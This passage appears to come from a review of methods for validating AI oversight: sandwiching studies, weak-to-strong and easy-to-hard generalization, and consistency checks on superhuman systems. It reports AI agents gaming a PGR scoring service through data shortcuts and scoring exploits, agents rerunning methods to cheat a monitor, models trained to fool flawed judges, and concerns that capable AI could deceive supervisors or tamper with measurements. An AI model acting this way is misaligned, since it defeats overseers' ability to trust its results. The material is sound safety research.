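| Accuracy on the 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters without help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
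| Raters with search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were even more accurate on the sentences the AI got right, at 84% to 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences it got wrong, so their average accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing raters AI arguments for both answers had no clear effect on either kind of sentence, perhaps because raters ignored the arguments.

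Combining the AI's verdicts with those of people who saw the quotations brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, were now significantly less accurate than unaided raters. Assistance that passes a sandwiching test with beginners may therefore fail with the same people a few months later.

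*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in tasks closer to AI oversight, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI agents. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Without help, committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%, but they were often right on different items. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

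The team tested two kinds of assistance. One used Sonnet to suggest up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. The other used Gemini to break a task into parts and fill in the parts where its confidence was high, leaving the rest to the person.

| | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall human accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
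| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Sonnet gets about 347 of every 1,000 items wrong. People working alone would get about 127 of those 347 right, but people who had seen Sonnet's suggestions would get only about 71 right. The people who saw the suggestions also did better on the items Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed, and reporting only that figure would have hidden the loss.

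Sonnet's suggestions often included the right answer, but people rarely chose it. On one test of deception, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, only 11% of those who picked a suggestion chose the right one. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. The top-ranked answer may have come with the most convincing reason.

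Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so assistance may not have caused the whole difference. The assistants had no web search, but the models in the comparison could use it on two of the datasets. The team also accepted datasets whose labels were only 90% accurate, so some answers counted as model errors may have been right. Even so, the drop appeared with both kinds of assistance, and Jain and colleagues had already found it in a study with separate groups of raters.

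### The dispute over the proposal

Cotra's post prompted an argument about whether such experiments could teach researchers anything about supervising more capable systems. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that any project that judges its success entirely by human feedback is bound to fail. He argued that it would produce models whose work looks good to people, including investors and engineers, so these models would also make the most impressive demonstrations.

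Wentworth thought sandwiching was the most promising part of the post because the expert check addresses this problem. It does so only if the experts, and any data from them, are kept entirely out of the non-experts' training process. Wentworth expected many readers to miss this requirement. Cotra endorsed it and regretted not emphasizing it more. By this standard, the experiment by Bowman and colleagues was not full sandwiching, because participants saw the answer key as they went along.

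Cotra also agreed that outputs can look good without being good, but doubted that projects relying on plain human feedback would be the most impressive, because a team that got non-experts to match experts would have achieved something more striking. Wentworth replied that this assumes some team can do that, and that if the problem is too hard, the most impressive results will come from people who avoid it.

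Their disagreement therefore came down to how hard the problem is. Cotra thought too few people had tried for anyone to know. Wentworth gave an 80% chance that no solution would work across many subjects without major conceptual progress, and gave the example of a business owner who knows no law and hires a lawyer to draft a contract. The lawyer knows the law but not exactly what the owner wants, so even after centuries of practice, the result is usually worse than an owner with legal training would have got.

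One reply was that the owner might do as well as an expert after a year of studying the law, and that a large enough team of assistants might substitute for that year. Later experiments gave some support to both sides. Shi and colleagues found that people with an AI adviser caught fewer of its mistakes, as Wentworth would expect. Jain and colleagues found a kind of help that avoided this problem, but only for fact-checking and only until the raters had more practice.

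Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, commented on a draft of the post. Hubinger worried that people would spend their time on engineering for one task, such as medical advice, and learn little about supervision in general. Hubinger would have preferred to ask researchers to make models answer honestly. Cotra answered that researchers would then mostly correct errors that people can already see, and Hubinger found this fairly persuasive.

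Eliezer Yudkowsky viewed the proposal more favourably than Cotra had expected. He saw sandwiching as a way to study how to operate a capable AI without it fooling its supervisors. People who are easy to fool would act as the supervisors, and people who are harder to fool would check the results. This works only while the AI can't fool the second group too, and if researchers don't try too many times.

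Another commenter objected that sandwiching assumes an agreed standard of expertise. Doctors broadly agree on what good medical advice is, but moral experts don't agree about abortion, and a non-expert who disagrees with them isn't necessarily mistaken. Wentworth thought such disagreements mattered little for AI safety. Either way, sandwiching can't validate a reward signal for questions that divide the experts.

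### From below expert level to above it

Every sandwiching result comes from a task that experts can check, but developers want to use the method on tasks that experts can't check. Cotra argued that if the same kind of help works in several subjects, and for people at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason for it to stop working when models go from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This argument is reasonable for a small increase in model ability but weaker for a large one, because several conditions may change together.

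When a model outperforms every expert, no expert can confirm the result. Cotra suggested some partial substitutes. To test supervision of a model that picks stocks better than any analyst, researchers could give both analysts and ordinary people the best available assistance and see whether the two groups train similar models. If they do, the assistance may be supplying what the supervisors lack, or it may have misled both groups in the same way. Researchers could instead wait a year to see which stocks went up, though Cotra was uneasy about relying on outcomes alone because a sufficiently capable AI might tamper with the measurements.

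The errors may also be of a kind the experiments never included. People did well on QuALITY when they could look up a quotation, and on fact-checking when they could read the source. They mainly lacked time or information. An expert faced with a superhuman proof or research plan may instead lack the concepts needed to understand it, which a quotation won't supply.

Researchers could get some warning of this by varying the knowledge gap between supervisor and model. Suppose school students, undergraduates and people with doctorates all supervise the same chemistry model with the same help. If all three groups do equally well, there is some reason to expect the method to work across a wider gap. If the results get steadily worse as the supervisors know less, the method is unlikely to work for experts supervising a model that knows far more than they do.

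Finally, training may push the model to satisfy the judge. Bowman, Jain and Shi and their colleagues didn't train the models they used on the participants' verdicts, so nothing pushed the models towards answers that would fool the participants. Yudkowsky warned about this in his comments. Researchers who extend a method to more capable systems should state the conditions that held in their experiment, such as only a little optimization, an AI that couldn't model human psychology in detail, and similar situations in training and testing.

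### Training a model against the judge

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) tests this last change directly. An ordinary sandwiching experiment might succeed only because the model never happened to find the judge's weaknesses during training. The study therefore rewards the model for finding them, by favouring outputs that a flawed judge scores high and a reliable judge scores low. When the two judges agree, the reward is the same as usual.

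The task is a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A language model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping when it reaches a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses.

The judges are also programs, which lets the researchers choose their flaws. A lazy judge overlooks two of the good words, and a negligent judge overlooks two of the bad ones. A biased judge considers all the words but underestimates how similar two of the bad ones are to the clue. The study compares three ways of using these judges:

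- In direct scoring, the judge estimates the score from the clue alone.
- In consultancy, the model lists the good words it is aiming for, and the judge decides whether the guesser will pick them all. This makes up for laziness.
- In the critique method, a second model also points out bad words that the guesser might pick first. This makes up for both laziness and negligence.

The table gives the true score after training, first without the reward for fooling the judge and then with a strong one:

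| Method | Negligent judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.69 → 1.46 |
| Consultancy | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.76 → 2.38 |
| Critiques | 2.95 → 2.87 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

With direct scoring, the negligent judge's average score for the model fell from 4.22 to 4.00 after the researchers added the extra reward. The true score fell from 2.78 to 1.73, so the judge's scores barely reflected how much worse the clues had become.

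Critiques protected the negligent judge almost completely, but the researchers knew the flaw and chose a method that corrects it, and they acknowledge that their code guaranteed the protection. The biased judge's result is more informative because neither method was designed to correct its flaw. A person who misjudges whether a law would serve its purpose has a similar problem. An assistant can read every clause and predict the law's effects, but the person still has to decide whether those effects are good. The researchers recommend that anyone who expects a sandwiching result to carry over to a new setting explain which of the supervisor's weaknesses the method corrects and why it would also correct them there.

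Real supervisors have weaknesses that nobody has listed, and a ten-word game gives a model few ways to exploit a judge. The results also depended on how the researchers searched for high-scoring clues. They tested a program in place of the trained model that sampled clues and kept the one with the highest reward. With critiques and the biased judge, the extra reward lowered the trained model's true score by only 0.2, but it lowered the search program's from 2.25 to 1.16. A supervision method that works against one way of optimizing may therefore fail against another, even with the same judge.

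## Weak-to-strong experiments: weak models standing in for human supervisors

Sandwiching experiments are slow and expensive because they need both non-experts and experts. Weak-to-strong experiments replace the non-experts with a small AI model and the experts with an answer key, so researchers can run them cheaply and often. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced this design to test whether a strong model trained on a weak model's flawed labels can become more accurate than the weak model. If it can, people might be able to train a model using their own judgments, even when those judgments are often wrong.

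Unlike sandwiching, where researchers try to improve the supervisor's judgment, a weak-to-strong experiment mostly leaves the supervisor's mistakes in place. Researchers hope that the student will learn the intended task despite those mistakes.

### The performance gap recovered

A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Researchers train a small model on half of a dataset, using the true labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
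2. The weak supervisor labels the other half and makes some mistakes.
3. The researchers train a much larger model, the student, on these weak labels.
4. They train another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, which stands for everything the larger model knows about the task.
5. They test all three models on new items whose true labels they know.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes:

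$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0. A student with a PGR of 1 does as well as if it had been trained on the true labels, but in this example it would still be wrong 10% of the time. PGR is very sensitive to noise when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, one percentage point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5.

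Both the ceiling and the final test require true labels, which Burns and colleagues acknowledge nobody will have for tasks that humans can't evaluate. A developer can therefore use PGR to validate a training method on tasks with true labels, but can't compute it on the tasks the method is meant for.

Testing the student against the weak labels instead would favour a student that copied its teacher's mistakes, the same problem that held-out human grades have.

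### What the OpenAI experiments found

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task:

| Task | What the student had to predict | PGR from simply training on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Yes-or-no answers on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
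| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but above 40% for some small gaps |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which of two replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Surprisingly, students nearly always beat the teachers they were trained to imitate. This is probably because the larger model already had much of the knowledge it needed and mostly learned from the weak labels which knowledge to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves that this can happen in a simplified reward model whose pretraining has already narrowed down where the relevant feature lies.

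The reward-modelling result matters most for validating reward signals, and it was the worst of the three. Its "true" labels were also human preferences, so even a student with a PGR of 1 could have learned to favour persuasive wrong answers. The other two results mostly avoid this problem.

An extra training term improved the language results by reinforcing the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's predictions matched the true labels more often than they matched the labels it had trained on. But no method worked well on every task.

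A student's true accuracy often rose early in training, then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than using weak labels to decide when to stop. Burns and colleagues call stopping at peak true accuracy "cheating", since a developer without true labels couldn't do it. The 10-point gap roughly measures what that developer loses by having only the supervisor's judgment.

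### How weak models differ from people

How well a student does depends on what kind of mistakes its teacher makes. If the mistakes are random, the student can't learn to predict them, and with enough data it learns the correct pattern. But if the teacher wrongly rejects every long answer, the student can easily learn to do the same.

Burns and colleagues tested this by creating sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different items, such as random ones or the longest ones. The students' results varied greatly. In a separate experiment, they made the teacher easy to copy by adding its label to every prompt. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term.

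A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a student can learn from it, as *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues mathematically. A student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one.

The main reason to doubt that these results apply to people is that future models may copy human errors more readily than the students copied their teachers' errors. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did. But future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from huge amounts of human writing. A model that can predict which wrong answers will persuade a person could learn to approve those answers, and its PGR would then be much lower than these experiments suggest.

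Burns and colleagues also point out that their students had probably seen similar tasks, with human answers, during pretraining. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out because no person has written it down. They partly tested this with image models that had learned from pictures without labels. The supervisor, an old image classifier, AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The two students recovered 58% and 42% of the gap, so the effect doesn't require the student to have seen labels during pretraining. However, people can still label these pictures.

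Other assumptions remained untested. The plan assumes that a pretrained model has no long-term goals it would hide from its supervisors, and that whatever the student learns will either withstand optimization or need only a little of it. The team measured the reward models' accuracy but didn't train anything against them, so a high PGR wouldn't have shown that they resist reward hacking.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that earlier weak-to-strong studies generally assumed clean data, although in practice both the weak teacher and the data are often systematically biased. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that confidently wrong labels can do severe damage when the new data differ from the old.

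### Training on easy items

A developer may not need unreliable labels. People can often grade the easy items in a subject correctly, so the developer could train the model only on those and hope that it also learns to handle the hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalization. The training labels are then correct, and the only uncertainty is whether the skill carries over to the hard items.

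Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that it often does. In one test, they gave a model high-school science questions with answers, then tested it on college questions. Their measure resembles PGR, but the starting point is the strong model's own performance without any training examples:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

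All three terms are scores on hard items. The model learns from easy items for the first score, hard items for the second and no items for the third. Across four question-answering datasets, training on easy items usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, though the benefit sometimes began to decline when the easy items were much easier than the hard ones.

Hase and colleagues chose this starting point because a strong model can beat a trained weak one without any supervision. PGR would then be positive even if the student had learned nothing from the weak labels. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the strong model scores 78% before training. A student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.5, even though training on the weak labels made it worse. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, some students with very weak teachers also did worse than the same models without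 training.

The newer measure can also make a method look better than it is. If a model scores 50% untrained, 57% after easy training and 58% after hard training, easy training recovers 87.5% of the gap, but the model still gets 43% of the hard items wrong.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in six datasets into ten difficulty levels, based on how thousands of language models had done on them. They trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The benefit of training shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes a model did worse than before training. Burns and colleagues had also found that training on easy chess puzzles left performance on the hardest ones unchanged or slightly worse.

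The disagreement with Hase and colleagues may be partly due to different definitions of "hard". Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by how hard they were for models, and found that this ranking had little to do with common measures of how hard questions are for people. For validation, the important boundary is where human labels stop being trustworthy. Some questions beyond that boundary may be easy for a model, so the newer results don't rule out training on questions that are easy for people. But a developer can't tell which questions beyond the boundary are easy for the model without some way to grade its answers.

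Reward models may generalize to harder problems better than the models that produce answers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) used competition mathematics problems in five levels and provided solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. According to Kordi and colleagues, reward models trained on the easy problems could generalize to the hard ones, while models that wrote solutions didn't necessarily. If this also holds for other subjects, a reward model could be useful on problems somewhat too hard for people to grade. The study could check performance on the hard problems only because they had recorded answers.

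### Agents that search for better methods

Because PGR is a single number that a program can compute, AI agents can try to raise it without human help. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on this problem at Anthropic in 2026. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times as large. There were three datasets:

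- In chat preference, the models predicted which of two replies was better.
- In mathematics, they judged whether a solution was correct.
- In coding, they judged whether a program was correct.

The agents worked on the chat dataset, and the team kept the other two to test whether the agents' methods carried over. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours combined, at a cost of about $18,000. Each started from a different idea, and they shared results and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97, nearly the same as training on true labels.

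Many of the methods drew heavily on what the student already knew. One, which reached 0.78, compared each weak label with the untrained student's own preference, estimated when the teacher was likely to be wrong, corrected the labels accordingly, and then trained the student on them.

The researchers next applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding. They could adjust settings but couldn't add or remove any part of a method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results:

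| Method | PGR on mathematics | PGR on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher |

The best method's score on coding was still about double the human baseline. The second method failed there because it relied on the student's initial predictions, which were much worse for coding than for mathematics.

Finally, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the model's own preferences well enough, since they tried only a very simple way of asking for them. The study provides no evidence that such methods work on large models, though one failed attempt is only weak evidence that they can't.

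### Optimizing against a test with true labels

The agents never had direct access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and get back a PGR. They used this to game the test in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data that gave away the answers, and others exploited the scoring process. When the team fixed one problem, the agents found others. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

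PGR alone couldn't have exposed the problem, because it depends only on how accurate the final predictions are. Suppose a student gets every answer right because correct solutions in the dataset have a distinctive format. Its PGR is at least 1, even though it has learned nothing from the weak teacher. On a real task without ground truth, that pattern might not exist, and the method would then be useless.

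The standard way to catch such shortcuts is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ in some way from the training data. Each of the three datasets had one, but some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on the test data. In coding, for example, the easier training problems and the harder test problems came from the same collection, so a pattern in the whole collection could appear in both. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded that researchers should test ideas from AI agents on entirely new datasets, as the team had done with the chat methods.

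Picking the best of many results also inflates the score through luck, though this is a smaller problem. Suppose researchers test 100 methods, each 75% accurate, on 1,000 items. If the methods' errors are independent, the best score will be about 3.4 points too high on average. With a 30-point gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling, this adds about 0.11 to the PGR. A larger test set reduces this error but doesn't remove a shortcut. Limiting submissions also helps, but in this study the gaming stopped only at very strict limits, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

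A metric can therefore stop being good evidence that a method works once someone optimizes against it, even if its labels are all correct. The agents had used the chat test throughout their search, so the 0.97 on chat is weaker evidence than the 0.94 and 0.47 on the datasets they hadn't worked on.

Anthropic hopes better weak-to-strong methods could one day train agents to assess fuzzier research questions, such as how well someone has planned a project. Nobody could compute the PGR for those questions, so confidence in the method would have to come from its results on many different tasks with known answers.

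### Ten measurable alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI agents on a wider problem, with stronger safeguards. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods to try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking. The study had no weak teacher, and benchmarks measured whether the behaviour improved.

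For each failure, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero. A monitor checked each method's code before training, and the agents never saw the test examples.

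The team also kept one benchmark per failure secret from the agents, and the top method did better than the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap on the benchmarks they worked on. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large and in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the improvement didn't generalize when the agents worked on only one benchmark.

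The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures that the humans had worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly for rerunning the same method to try to get a higher score by luck. None of the 39 is among the study's reported results.

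Even with these safeguards, passing shows only that a method did well enough on what the tests measure. The team rejected any method that clearly harmed general ability, but *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) explains that the check was too imprecise to detect moderate harm. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every method still passed. The Petri tests and some benchmarks also relied on AI judges, so their results are only as trustworthy as those judges.

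In the study's most ambitious test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri test covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had optimized for the Petri score, so unlike the earlier Petri tests, this one wasn't independent of the search.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that their results apply only to problems that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Some failures have no benchmark because they are too new, or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. The agents working on these failures would have no score to improve.

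## Consistency checks: finding errors without knowing the right answer

Consistency checks can find some errors without a benchmark by testing whether several outputs can all be correct together. For example, if an AI judge prefers report A to report B, but prefers B when it reads the same reports in the opposite order, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, whichever report is better.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using these checks on systems that outperform every human who might grade them. A person who can't tell whether either of two outputs is right may still notice that they conflict.

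### From a contradiction to an error rate

Each check has two parts. P is a relation between inputs that a person can verify, and Q is a relation that must then hold between the correct answers, whatever those are:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(y_1, y_2, \ldots)$$

Here the x's are inputs and the y's are their true answers. If a system's outputs break Q, they can't all be true. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't reveal which.

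The idea comes from software engineering, where engineers use metamorphic testing to check programs whose correct output they don't know. For example, someone testing a program that finds the shortest footpath between two places may not know its correct length, but the length from A to B should equal the length from B to A.

Contradictions also put a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose a developer tests N separate pairs of outputs and finds that a share v of the pairs is contradictory. Each contradictory pair contains at least one wrong output, so at least vN of the 2N outputs are wrong:

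$$\text{share of outputs that are wrong} \;\ge\; \frac{vN}{2N} = \frac{v}{2}$$

If a judge contradicts itself on 30 of 100 pairs of verdicts, at least 15% of its 200 verdicts are wrong. The pairs must share no verdicts, because one wrong verdict can contradict many right ones, and the developer would then count the same error several times. If a fraction v of separate groups of k verdicts contain a contradiction, at least v/k of all the verdicts are wrong.

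Consistency checks put no useful upper limit on a judge's error rate. If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on statements and their negations, and contradicts itself on a fraction v of the pairs, its error rate lies between v/2 and 1 − v/2. This is because each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong verdict, while each consistent pair contains either none or two. A judge that never contradicts itself could therefore have any error rate from 0% to 100%.

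How close v/2 comes to the real error rate depends on the kind of error. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time and its errors within a pair are independent, it contradicts itself on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of pairs. The limit v/2 is then 9%, close to the real 10%. But if the judge misunderstands a tenth of the topics and gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, v is 0. Consistency checks are therefore good at finding random errors but can miss systematic ones entirely.

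### A judge that reverses every verdict

Negation, rewording and order-swap checks can't detect a judge that is always wrong, because they test only how its outputs relate to one another, and reversing every output leaves those relations unchanged. Suppose a judge calls every true claim false and every false claim true. It passes the negation check because it gives opposite verdicts on a claim and its negation. It passes the rewording check because it gives the same wrong verdict on both wordings. If it also ranks reports from worst to best, it passes the order-swap check because its ranking stays the same when the reports are presented in a different order.

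A judge that gets every comparison backwards can still give the same verdict when the reports are swapped. Few real judges are like that, but one that always prefers the longer report would also pass this check, because swapping the reports doesn't change their lengths. People can be consistent and wrong too. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five people which of two blog posts a man had written. Their answers were perfectly consistent but only 60% correct on the test posts, where guessing would give 50%.

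A check can also require a verdict to change, as Chen, Chen and colleagues did with substantive edits to scientific claims. But someone has to decide which edits are substantive, so this kind of check relies on human judgment.

### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Chess offers a real superhuman system to test. No grandmaster can reliably correct a top engine's evaluation of a difficult position, but a beginner can see that two positions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates each position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (that player will win). They used four rules:

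- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation.
- **Recommended moves:** playing the engine's own best move shouldn't change it much either.
- **Position mirroring:** if White and Black swap situations, the evaluation should stay the same for the player in each situation.
- **Board transformations:** without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game.

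| Rule | Tests | Evaluations differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.07% | Below 0.01% |

The 6.1% comes from artificial positions with randomly chosen pieces and no pawns, which are rare in master games, so it isn't an estimate of how often Leela errs in normal play. Each test compared eight evaluations, one of the original board and seven of transformed versions. If two of them differ by more than 0.1, at least one is off by more than 0.05, whatever the true value is. The tests therefore prove that at least about 0.8% of the evaluations (6.1% divided by eight) were off by that much.

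Large contradictions were rare but could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

When the researchers let Leela search eight times as many positions before each evaluation, the number of failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. They also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions larger. For differences above 0.75, the algorithm found failures in up to 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. For differences above 0.1, it found no more failures than random sampling did. A random test can therefore measure small errors fairly well but badly understate how many severe ones an optimizer could find.

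### Legal decisions

Consistency checks can also work where people disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied a suspect bail but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. Lawyers might disagree about whether a particular suspect should get bail, but hardly any would defend both decisions.

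A second legal test used a model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction. But when the researchers reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. As in chess, a search aimed at the system's weak points found many more inconsistencies than random testing did.

### Do consistent forecasters turn out to be right?

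Forecasting is especially useful for studying these checks because the true answers eventually become known, so researchers can measure a forecaster's consistency now and its accuracy later. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

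*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested language models with ten checks. It measured the size of a contradiction by how much a gambler could be sure to win from it. For example, suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election. A gambler could sell a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents that pays $1 if the candidate wins. The gambler would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, for a sure profit of at least 20 cents. The paper's pricing rule is more complicated but follows the same principle.

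By this measure, o1-mini, a reasoning model of the time, failed more than half of the negation checks. The team then compared each model's contradictions with its Brier score on questions that had since been resolved:

| Check | Correlation on prediction-market questions | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
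| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive figure means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The conditional check did best. It tests whether the chance of one event, multiplied by the chance of a second event given the first, equals the chance of both. The negation check was useful on one set of questions and misleading on the other.

These correlations are encouraging but not strong evidence. The team tested only a limited range of forecasters, and 0.92 is the best of many correlations, so it is probably partly luck. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, the exam benchmark, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the combined checks.

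Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. A forecaster that assigns 50% to every question would pass the negation and rewording checks while providing no information about the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its forecasts to remove contradictions. It improved on the checks it had adjusted for, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. Fluri and colleagues had a similar result when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while strong rewording failures rose slightly, from 12.5% to 17.3%.

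Newer models do better on simple checks. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the models it tested correctly handled sets of events that exclude or imply one another. But a forecaster can still contradict itself when it answers related questions separately, as Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, using GPT-5.1 with web search. They compared several ways of fixing this:

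| Method | Contradictions removed | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | All | −2.8% |
| Revision by a language model with no special training | All | +4.0% |
| Average of ten forecasts | About half | −6.6% |
| Revision by a model trained to use the forecaster's reasoning | 82% to 90% | −9.3% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were the least accurate of the four. Correcting a contradiction can make an individual forecast worse. For example, if a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and its negation 50%, the smallest consistent change takes 20 points off each, leaving 70% and 30%. If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.26 to 0.18, but the forecast of the event itself, probably the one people wanted, is less accurate than before.

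The best method also relied on more than logic. Its improvement shrank to 2.7% without the forecaster's reasoning, so most of the benefit came from weighing the evidence behind the conflicting forecasts. Its training also used the outcomes of real events, which a developer wouldn't have for questions nobody can settle.

### Consistency as a source of labels

If true answers must be consistent, a developer might try to find them by searching for consistent ones. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and three co-authors introduced in 2022, does this inside a language model. It pairs each question with the answer "yes" and then with the answer "no". A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, assigns each version a probability of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize this quantity:

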